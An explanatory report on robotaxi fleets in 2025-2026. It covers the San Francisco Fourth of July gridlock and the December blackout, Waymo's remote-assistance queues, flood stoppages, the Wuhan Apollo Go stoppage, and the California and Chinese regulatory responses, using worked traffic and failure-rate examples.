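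With 2,500 selfish drivers, 1,000 go north, 1,000 go south and 500 use the link. Each narrow street carries 1,500 cars and takes 15 minutes, so all three routes take 30 minutes and nobody uses the ring road. If 300 of the cars are considerate instead, they count a northern or southern trip as 45 minutes, because it adds 15 minutes of delay for others, so they take the ring road. That frees space on the narrow streets, but 300 of the remaining drivers switch to the link and fill that space again. The selfish drivers still take 30 minutes, the considerate cars take 35, and the average rises to 30.6.

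The considerate cars err by treating everyone else's route as fixed. Central control does not necessarily correct this error. Yi and Wei prove that a planner routing the whole automated fleet reaches the same equilibrium as cars choosing separately if travel times are convex, meaning each additional car slows a road by at least as much as the one before. In the example, a planner that anticipated the other drivers' response would leave its cars where they were.

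Yi and Wei also cite an earlier proof by Brown and Marden that any rule designed without knowledge of the road network must worsen travel times on some networks if it improves them on others. A company would therefore have to test a routing policy on each city's streets, and a good result in Phoenix would not show that the policy works in San Francisco. These models describe steady traffic in which every car eventually gets through, so they do not apply once a stalled car has closed the road.

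### A fleet that follows the last traffic report

Equilibrium models also assume that traffic settles. It may not if a large fleet reacts all at once to old information. In the example with roads A and B, suppose 1,500 drivers use A out of habit, and a fleet operator sends all 1,000 of its cars to whichever road was faster in the previous report.

If the fleet starts on A, that road carries 2,500 cars and takes 35 minutes. The report shows that B is faster, so all 1,000 fleet cars move to B. A then carries 1,500 cars and takes 25 minutes, so the whole fleet moves back after the next report. The fleet is on the slower road every time. Its trips alternate between 35 and 30 minutes, an average of 32.5, when an even split would give every car 30. Trips for the other 1,500 drivers on A alternate between 35 and 25 minutes.

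Drivers using navigation apps can produce the same effect, but they leave at different times and some ignore the advice. A fleet that follows one rule lacks that variety unless its designers add it. The accounts of 4 July contain no evidence that Waymo's cars swung between streets in this way, and crowded exits and stalled cars are enough to explain the queues.

### Whether selfish learned drivers can help

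In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) reach a more hopeful result in simulation. They used reinforcement learning to train automated cars to change lanes, rewarding each car only for its own speed. The cars sensed traffic within 100 m and drove without external coordination. In a range of scenarios, both the automated cars and the human drivers were better off than in fully mixed traffic.

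The explanation depends on how cars arrange themselves on the road. In Chen and colleagues' example, automated cars keep shorter gaps than people do. Cars of the same type waste less space when they group together. Suppose fully mixed traffic moves at 15 m/s, and that at this speed, if the two types were separated, automated cars would need 35% of the road and human drivers 55%. The two groups could then share the spare 10%, and both could go faster. If their needs add up to more than 100%, separation offers no such gain.

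This result concerns lane changes, while the theory that selfish drivers produce the bad outcome concerns route choice, so the two need not conflict. Changing lanes may improve how cars are arranged on a road, but in Yi and Wei's model, travel time depends only on how many cars use the road. A driver who joins road A only adds to that number, so replacing selfish people with selfish machines would make no difference.

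Researchers disagree more directly about whether automated cars use road space efficiently. Chen and colleagues themselves cite simulations and field experiments in which poorly designed automated cars reduced capacity or made traffic unstable. Lyu and colleagues found that at 36 km/h automated cars left longer gaps than people did, the opposite of the assumption in the illustration. The benefit is therefore more plausible on a fast road than on the streets around a fireworks show.

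### Limits on dispatch

With a cap of ten fleet cars per street, the dispatch software would have refused the other 40 orders in Walz's prank or asked those passengers to walk to another street. The software has to count cars on their way as well as those already there, or it will detect the problem only when they arrive. A cap prevents one company's cars from piling up, but it does not keep the street clear, because other drivers can refill the space as they refill road A. Several robotaxi companies with separate caps could also overload a street together.

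San Francisco used a stricter version for Fleet Week, a naval festival, in October 2026. Transit officials banned Waymo pick-ups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf, and closed much of the waterfront to the cars (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that officials based the restrictions on lessons from 4 July. Passengers may gather just outside the boundary and create a new queue, so pick-up points there need their own caps.

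The most drastic limit is to stop the service. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), Waymo did so across the Bay Area from 23 November 2026 because of forecast storms. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that bans during major events could work in the short term but not permanently. A ban on the night of a fireworks show would also affect people who need to travel for other reasons, such as a hospital technician going to work.

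Staggered rerouting reduces the swings between roads. If only 100 of the fleet's 1,000 cars may change route after each report, the fleet moves gradually from A to B until the two roads take the same time. It can overshoot by at most 100 cars, which changes the time on A by one minute instead of ten. Staggering also slows the fleet's response when a road closes, so cars heading straight for a closure should be exempt from the wait.

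A live feed of road closures from the city would keep cars from driving into streets they cannot leave. It works best for planned closures, because someone has to add an unplanned closure to the feed before any car can receive it. The feed also needs a data connection, so a fleet could prepare for lost phone service by loading an event's closures and exit routes into each car beforehand.

A federal bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced in July 2026 would give officials a 24-hour hotline to robotaxi companies and a way to close areas to their cars during emergencies. The bill did not include extra money for training public safety agencies, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. A holiday crowd may not count as an emergency until the streets are already full, so the power to close areas would have to cover planned events to prevent a repeat of 4 July.

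Lurie asked for evidence before deployment as well as tools for use on the night. According to EVWire, his proposed standards would require companies to show they can clear disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data and cope with unusually heavy traffic. Barmann (2026) notes in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Lurie does not seem to have sought a ban at major events. Waymo replied that it had successfully served World Cup matches, the Super Bowl and the NBA All-Star Weekend. That record counts in Waymo's favour, but it is weak evidence of how its cars would handle a crowd leaving through a few park roads beside a closed bridge.

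A battery reserve would be the simplest protection against the failure that Waymo has confirmed. If a stationary car uses 3 kW for its computers, sensors and heating, it will use 12 kWh in a four-hour queue. The dispatch software could send a car into a crowded area only if its battery would still hold that much after the trip and the drive back to a charger. The check has to happen before the car enters, because a car that runs low in a jam can't reach a charger.

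## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo's own procedures helped block streets in San Francisco during a power cut on the evening of 20 December 2025. Its cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first and waited for the reply. That evening they sent so many requests that replies came late, leaving some cars stopped at the junctions. On 4 July 2026, by contrast, Waymo's cars mostly got stuck in a jam that other traffic had started.

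### From noon to 11 pm

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). CBT News reported that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later. Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed account of its fleet's operations that day in written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers.

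Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. It detected a few dark signals as early as noon, and for several hours its cars drove through them without notable trouble. At about 3 pm the company began to call some cars back, only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or returning them to depots.

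Waymo attributes the surge to the scale of the outage and the caution of its software. The sun set a few minutes before five that day, so the streets had just become dark. This may have lowered the software's confidence in what its cameras detected, though Waymo does not mention it. By the company's account, nothing in the cars had broken, whereas in Wuhan in March 2026 a system fault stopped robotaxis at the same time.

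Waymo took 55 minutes after the surge to suspend service, partly because of company policy. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

### What the count of 1,593 stops includes

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, an average of nearly two per car. The company initially withheld this number, and its representative told the commission on 9 January that the figures were trade secrets, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released the number three weeks later, after a judge had called for written answers, and described the disclosure as voluntary.

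The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. But Waymo says its total of 1,593 may include cars held up by ordinary congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle in front, and that it cannot always tell whether a car really needed the help it received. The number of long stops at dark signals was therefore lower, but Waymo has not published it. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been at most 23 of them for every 100 successful crossings.

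In other ways, the count understates the disruption. It leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and it counts a car that blocked a lane for three minutes the same as one that blocked it for forty. When the commission asked how long the stoppages had lasted, Waymo gave the times of the surge and the suspension but no durations for the stoppages.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The others, at most 63, ended with someone retrieving the car, and Waymo notes that some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic. This is consistent with city officials' count of more than 60 cars that people had to move, reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

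### The city's account

Waymo and the city disagree about who moved the cars. Waymo told the commission it knew of two that police, firefighters or other first responders had moved. Mary Ellen Carroll, the director of the city's emergency department, told the March hearing that responders had to move many, and that they had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company. The Voice of San Francisco's report of the hearing gives no number from Carroll. Waymo's retrieval crews may have moved most of the 60 cars, but neither side has published a list that would settle the question.

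Carroll's staff also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie got through quickly, but only by contacting Waymo's executives. Cooper accepted full responsibility for these communication failures.

The hearing also included video of fire engines and city buses stuck behind Waymos. Pat Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, said a firefighter had to deal with a Waymo that intruded on an emergency scene. Waymo's representative had conceded in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The 96% figure does not reflect these delays, because Waymo counts a stop as resolved if the robotaxi eventually drives away unaided, even if a fire engine has waited three minutes behind it.

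The cars made existing congestion worse, as they had on 4 July, but this evidence does not show that they caused the citywide gridlock. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the dead signals, and the city had advised people to stay at home. Unlike on 4 July, the cars added to the congestion by waiting for permission to cross intersections with dead signals, which they could already do on their own.

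### Why the cars asked

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, the usual rule in California. Each driver stops, and they cross in the order they arrived. Sometimes the car also sends a request to remote assistance, where a person checks that it is safe and appropriate to go. The car waits until it receives an answer.

This is a sensible precaution for a single dark signal, because low sun or a badly placed lorry can make a working light look dead, and driving through a red light by mistake is far more dangerous than pausing for a few seconds. Waymo introduced the check early in its deployment and says it worked well in smaller outages. But the company had not adjusted it to the size of its fleet, and in a blackout hundreds of cars make the same request on the same evening.

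By March 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. There are no public figures for how many were on duty in December, how many requests came in or how long they took to answer.

Such a team can fall behind quickly, and delays can last well after the surge that caused them. In an invented example, 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 a minute. At 38 requests a minute, almost every car gets a prompt answer. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait 15 minutes, although each answer still takes only 30 seconds. If requests then drop to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

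The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. This is realistic only if the fleet is much larger than the queue, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose instead that there are 900 cars, and that each sends one request for every 15 minutes it spends moving. At first they send 60 requests a minute. As more cars stop to wait, the rate falls, and the queue levels off at 300 cars, when the other 600 send exactly the 40 requests a minute that the team can clear.

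### How stopped cars produce more requests

A robotaxi waiting for help at a junction blocks the cars behind it, some of which are also robotaxis. Those robotaxis may have to ask for help getting around it, which lengthens the queue of requests that is keeping the first car there. In the invented fleet, the effect is severe if blocked streets make moving cars ask for help twice as often. The table also shows three ways to prevent the queue.

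| Change to the invented fleet | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 of 900 | 7.5 minutes |
| Moving cars ask twice as often | 600 of 900 | 15 minutes |
| Moving cars ask half as often | Very few | About 30 seconds |
| Twice as many assistants | Very few | About 30 seconds |
| Operator withdraws 400 cars at the start | Very few | About 30 seconds |

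The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. If three robotaxis are stopped in a row and the last one requested help first, answering it first achieves nothing, because it cannot move until the one at the front does. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written days after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that poor handling of the queue could produce "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a shortage of staff. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software handles each car separately.

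Smith also considered that the cars might have rejected every suggestion from the assistants as unsafe, or that the outage might have cut the cars off from the assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also raised the second possibility, since mobile phone networks had failed in places. Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation, since a surge of requests can arrive only over working connections and most of the cars eventually drove on. Lost connections could still have prolonged some of the stops, and an earthquake might cut off far more cars than this blackout did.

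### Whether a pause in a live lane counts as a safe stop

Smith's main objection concerns the minimal risk condition, the stable stop required of a car that cannot continue. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, sets no minimum quality for the stopping place. Smith has argued for four years that it should. In Smith's view, a car that halts in a live lane "in a way that a human driver would not" has not reached a minimal risk condition.

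The argument affects how regulators classify the car. Under J3016's levels of automated driving, a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it cannot cope, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith accepts that a car waiting for remote assistance is at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in traffic, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. That label would be a problem for a company testing cars without a driver in California. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's testing rules, requires such a company to certify that its cars are at level 4 or 5.

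Waymo told the commission that its cars wait as an ordinary precaution, to avoid entering a junction when they shouldn't, and that an answer usually comes promptly. It also said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address, because the cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and Waymo had already identified improvements.

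Both descriptions fit some of the stops. A car that waits ten seconds at a dark junction behaves like a hesitant driver, but after fifteen minutes it is an obstruction. The software may do the same thing in both cases, because the wait depends on the queue of requests to remote staff in another state or country. Inspecting the car alone therefore cannot show whether its pauses are acceptable.

The draft rules do not help much, because their definition mentions only the risk of a crash. A robotaxi stopped across a junction in crawling traffic may have a low risk of crashing, but it can still delay an ambulance. But a ban on every stop in a live lane would go too far, because a car whose sensors have failed may be safer stopping at once than driving to the kerb without them. A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. If no answer came within, say, a minute, a car with working sensors would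 have to pull over or cross the junction as it would any other four-way stop.

Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge", while Smith considers such conditions unusual but foreseeable. Some evidence supports Smith's view. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended emergency plans for automated transport, and Smith and co-author Matt Wansley had called for planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications.

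### Waymo's changes

Within days of the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages. By the end of January, it had an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. Staff could also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there to expect dark signals and reduces the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark light.

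The second measure is more effective because it removes the cause of the queue. In the invented fleet, halving the number of questions works as well as doubling the staff, without hiring anyone. The alert only helps if someone acts on it by marking the region or withdrawing cars. If Waymo had suspended its service ten minutes into the surge, the evening would probably have gone much better.

The change removes a human check. If the software mistakes a working red light inside a marked region for a dead one, no person will correct it, and one wrongly drawn region would affect every car inside it. Waymo has not published how often its assistants used to answer "no", a figure that would show how much protection the check provided.

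### The jam in Atlanta

Another large blackout would test these measures better than the later jams did. Those jams had other causes, so they provide little evidence about whether marking a region works, but they do show that Waymo's cars still stopped in live lanes.

In April 2026, three Waymos stopped side by side at a broken signal in Atlanta and blocked all three lanes in one direction. The signal was flashing red, which American drivers must treat as a stop sign. Miami Herald's *Waymo brings traffic to a standstill in major American city* connects the jam with the December blackout, but Waymo did not respond to the paper's request for comment, and the cause is unconfirmed. (The article also reports that Waymo received more than 7,000 requests in December. That was the number of dark signals its cars crossed.)

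If the three cars were waiting for confirmation, Waymo's new measures would have helped little, because one broken signal does not produce a surge large enough to set off an alert, and there is no blacked-out region to mark. Three cars with the same software can hesitate at a flashing light in the same way and block the whole road, while a single hesitant human driver blocks only one lane.

### Floods in 2026

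Waymo's first serious trouble with floods came because its cars were not cautious enough. In April 2026 floodwater swept an empty Waymo into a creek in San Antonio. The company then recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because their software could let them slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. On 20 May another empty car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck, and Waymo suspended its service there, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

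When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November, the reported problem was mostly that Waymos stopped in the road. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped at about 10:20 am in front of water spouting from a manhole. Two lanes were under water, and the car blocked one of the few that drivers could still use. A city supervisor indicated that several Waymos had stalled on Oak Street.

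Across the city, passenger Edward Frazer had spent an hour and a half on a trip from North Beach to Mission Bay. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. Frazer guessed that too many people were calling at once. If he was right, a queue like December's had formed again, this time on the passenger support line. In January, Waymo had told the commission that there was no sign that customers generally waited unreasonably long for support, and had opposed any required response time.

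Stopping for water is often the right decision. That same morning, firefighters rescued two people whose cars were stranded in floodwater. Frazer's car at least left the traffic lane each time it stopped, which is closer to what Smith wants than what the car on Oak Street did. But a human driver could have watched other drivers get through the shallow lane and followed them.

Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. That is an improvement on December, when it reacted only after the requests had piled up. But Frazer's trip began shortly before nine, so the cars had probably been having trouble for some time before the pause.

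Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, pausing service on 23 November. Lurie announced the pause the evening before (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*), and service stopped at 4 am with no date for its return (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing in advance reliably prevents stalled cars, but it only works for emergencies that somebody can forecast, and nobody forecast the substation fire.

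### California's emergency rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) lists 1 July as the date the parts on emergencies took effect. That was three days before the gridlock around the Golden Gate Bridge. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the requirements for companies that operate commercially.

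A company must now run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds, with staff who know the situation of the car involved. Officials standing near a car must be able to reach those staff just as quickly through a voice link. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or have it move as the official directs. The 30-second limit addresses Carroll's complaint about a 53-minute hold.

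Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area that automated vehicles must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet. Cars already inside may take much longer to leave, particularly if traffic has stopped. In a blackout they would also have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, so the order would work well only if they could do that without asking for help.

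The rules require a redundant communications network and a description of what the car does if its connection fails. They also require companies to describe how a car stops safely after its automated driving system fails, including how it moves out of active lanes "to the extent practicable". This is close to the lower limit Smith proposes, but the qualification gives companies a lot of discretion. The requirement arguably doesn't cover a car that is working normally and waiting for an answer, because its driving system hasn't failed.

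The rules on remote staff are looser. In the January draft, assistants need a driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. A company must describe to the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants to have available. The draft section on assistants sets no minimum number of staff and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. The 30-second rule applies to a firefighter's call to the company but not to a robotaxi's request for help, so a waiting car could hold up the drivers behind it for longer than 30 seconds.

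The state should at least get more information. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists vehicle immobilisations among the events that companies must now report. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather without suspending its whole permit, and California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The DMV could use that power to limit a fleet to the number of cars its assistants can support in a blackout, if it knew how many requests those cars would send.

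## The Wuhan robotaxi stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, a city of more than 12 million people in central China. A single fault seems to have stopped many of them at about the same time, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have explained what it was. When Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco the previous December, they did so a few at a time, while waiting for overloaded remote staff.

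### The evening of 31 March

The first cars stopped at 20:57, according to the police report that TechNode summarises. Some halted in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways, with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars had stopped. Other estimates range from about 80 to about 200. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Tech Brew, so most of the fleet apparently did not get stuck, though many of the others may have been parked at the time.

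Lu Guanggu's taxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the app kept showing the trip as active and that customer service did not answer Lu's repeated calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, and Apollo Go offered free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

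Another passenger had an easier time. The car turned a corner and stopped, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, and got out. Consumer Daily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) relays this account from another Chinese outlet. TechNode reports that SOS buttons failed in other cars and that some passengers called the police.

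Police said the passengers got out safely and no one was injured. But videos showed other drivers running into the stationary taxis, and TechNode reports several rear-end collisions. The lack of injuries was partly luck, since hitting a stationary car at expressway speed can easily kill someone.

### Competing accounts of the cause

In a preliminary finding, the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", but they did not specify whether the failure was in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them. Customer service agents blamed a network fault. The agents were dealing with stranded passengers and may have been repeating a script, so their explanation is weak evidence of the technical cause.

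Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's backend than had a driving software failure. An unnamed industry insider, quoted by Consumer Daily, thought that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check and that the cars had stopped as a precaution. Both explanations could be correct, since a server or network could have failed and the cars could have responded as designed. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents that sequence as fact but gives no source.

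Carscoops (2026) reports a different account, also from an unnamed source, in which Baidu's engineers sent the cars a command to stop where they were and collect data. If that is right, the connection to those cars was working, and the mistake was in the command.

The passengers' experiences slightly narrow the possible causes. Lu's car could still drive, and its SOS system was working by the time it moved off the carriageway. Another car's voice link worked within seconds. A complete loss of mobile coverage across the city is therefore unlikely, but a failure of Baidu's servers and a mistaken command both remain possible.

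Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation. In early September, Consumer Daily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. No official finding seems to have appeared since.

### Why figures for each car miss a shared fault

Robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on central cloud systems that the whole fleet shares, as Tech Brew points out. If one of these systems fails, many cars can fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Apollo Go had some warning of this in August 2024, when it suspended service because of a fault in its maps, according to Consumer Daily.

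If each car in a fleet of 1,000 fails one day in 1,000, and the failures have unrelated causes such as a flat tyre or a broken sensor, five or more cars will fail on the same day about once every nine months. The probability that a hundred will fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10^160.

If the cars also depend on a cloud service that fails one day in 1,000, and each failure stops the 100 cars in traffic at the time, then 100 cars will stop together about once every 2.7 years. But the average number of failures across the fleet rises only from 1 to 1.1 a day. Anyone who looked only at the failure rate per car would see a 10% increase and might attribute it to ordinary wear.

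Driving more miles doesn't reveal the problem much sooner. In one year, the fleet gathers 365,000 car-days of experience with tyres and sensors, but only 365 days with its one cloud service. The service has a 69% chance of getting through that year without failing. By the arithmetic Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, showing with 95% confidence that the service fails less often than one day in 1,000 would take about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years, regardless of fleet size.

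In November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if the comparison is fair, it is of little use to a city worried about another stoppage like the one in Wuhan. Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel by the middle of the year. A hundred stops over that distance average one every 2.4 million kilometres, which sounds excellent, and a count of crashes would omit most of those stops. It would be more useful for a city to know how many cars one fault can stop and how quickly the company can clear them.

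### What a car can do when it loses contact

Stopping in the lane is the simplest response. It requires only brakes and hazard lights, so the car can do it even if its cameras or map are unreliable. On a quiet street, that may be good enough. On an expressway, a driver approaching at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 m to stop. A bend or a lorry can hide a stationary car until the driver is closer than that. The passengers are also stuck, because getting out means stepping into traffic.

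Zhu told Wang that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Pulling over protects the passengers and the drivers behind, but the car must still be able to detect its surroundings, plan and change lanes without help. If an elevated road has no shoulder and the next exit is 2 km away, the car has to keep driving for another three minutes at 40 km/h. When a hundred cars pull over at once, the first few may fill the available space, so the software also needs an alternative place to stop.

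The third option is for the car to finish the trip using only its onboard software. This is usually best for the passenger, and it keeps the road clear. But the car can't receive updates about new road closures or get human help at a confusing junction, and its operator can't call it back. If the fault that cut the connection also damaged the car's map or software, driving on could be the most dangerous choice.

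A sensible design would base the car's response on what has failed. A car that has lost its connection but has working sensors could finish a short trip on familiar streets, or drive to a parking place if the trip is long. A car that can no longer detect other vehicles reliably should stop much sooner. The car has to tell these cases apart without help from the servers, and engineers have to test this by cutting the connection.

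The software also has to ignore brief losses of connection, such as those in a tunnel, so it usually waits for a set time before stopping the car. If every car in a fleet waits exactly 60 seconds, a server failure will make them all stop at the same time. Varying the delay would help only slightly, because stops in traffic spread over ten minutes cause nearly as much trouble as stops within one minute.

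### Keeping one fault from reaching the whole fleet

A company can limit the damage from software faults by releasing updates in stages. Suppose an update contains a fault that gives each car a 10% chance of stopping on any day. If all 1,000 cars in a fleet receive it overnight, about 100 will stop the next day. If only ten cars run it for the first three days, there is a 96% chance that at least one stops before the update reaches the rest of the fleet, and the company can withdraw it.

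The same trial has only a 3% chance of revealing a rarer fault that stops each car one day in 1,000, so the company needs a larger second stage. A fault that appears only when the connection fails may go undetected at every stage unless the connection happens to fail during the trial. Pan (2026) reports in *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？* that Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving software, tests individual functions, then how the modules work together, then the whole car, and finally carries out spot checks on commercial fleets.

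Nothing published shows that a software update caused the Wuhan stoppage. But if Carscoops' source is right about the command, the same precaution would have worked there. Engineers could send any command that stops cars to a handful of vehicles first, and the servers could block it from reaching more until a second person approves. Real emergencies, such as a flaw that makes cars drive through red lights, would need an exception.

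Servers need similar treatment. The invented fleet could be split into ten groups of 100 cars, each with its own servers. If each set of servers still failed one day in 1,000, some group would fail about every 100 days, but only about ten cars would stop. The average number of stopped cars would be the same, but a city can tow ten cars far more easily than a hundred. Each group should be spread across the city so that the ten stopped cars are less likely to all block the same district.

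A backup protects the fleet only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. Suppose a car has two mobile connections from different operators, and each fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both connections will fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But if both depend on one login server that fails one day in 1,000, the car will lose contact on about 11 days in 10,000, ten of them because of the server. The support line in Wuhan had a similar weakness, because the stoppage made hundreds of passengers call for help at once.

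Onboard driving software is the best backup for a lost connection because it doesn't need one. But every car runs the same software, so a mistake in it can affect as many cars as a server failure. A driving error of this kind kept Waymo's cars off California's freeways in November 2026.

### The halt to new permits

Consumer Daily reports that Apollo Go's customer service said the day after the stoppage that all service in Wuhan had been suspended, but Wang reports that customer service said operations had resumed. Any resumption was brief, since unnamed sources told Bloomberg that by late April the Wuhan operation was suspended while local authorities investigated. The Star carried Bloomberg's report as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

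Bloomberg's sources also said China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 cars. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to new cities, but existing services elsewhere could continue. Three national agencies had told cities with robotaxis to review their own safety and monitor the cars more closely. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the halt and that the ministries did not respond to questions.

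The freeze also affected Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped. There was a reasonable case for including them, because other fleets could have the same weakness and a pause gave every company time to look for it. The case would have been much stronger if the authorities had published the cause. Carscoops reports that officials ordered eight companies to carry out a "comprehensive self-inspection", but a company outside Baidu might not know whether to inspect its servers, its fallback software or the commands its engineers can send.

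On 21 July, Momenta announced that it had received approval to test robotaxis in Shenzhen (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). Two days later, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that robotaxi authorisations were in force again after several months.

In August, Wuhan residents began posting that they could order Apollo Go cars in some outer districts. Consumer Daily found that users in the city's economic development zone completed trips, while people in Caidian district could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. Outer districts are a sensible place to restart because a stopped car there blocks fewer people. On 18 August, Apollo Go changed its terms of service, which now list network failures and interrupted communications among the risks that passengers accept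 when they order a ride. The change may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but it doesn't help a driver who runs into the back of a stopped taxi.

### New technical requirements

China approved its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Drafting began in 2025, before the Wuhan stoppage, according to the industry ministry's announcement (2026).

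The standard does address what went wrong in Wuhan. Sun Hang, who helped draft it, told Tang (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线*, that a Level 4 car that cannot continue must aim to stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A stop in the fast lane of an elevated road would miss that aim. Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum quality of stopping place, and the standard comes close to this.

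The draft completed in June also required the car's own system to respond reasonably when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and barred it from leaving the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网科技. The final text covers remote assistance too, TechNode reports. If it keeps the June requirement, a company will have to show that its cars can respond reasonably on their own when the servers go down.

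Manufacturers must also keep a safety file, a form of safety case. Pan reports that a company has to update the file whenever it enlarges its fleet, adds an operating area or releases new software. Inspectors can then ask how many cars depend on one server. However, the standard's main benchmark is driving at least as safely as a competent, attentive person. A fleet could meet that benchmark on every ordinary day and still stop all at once.

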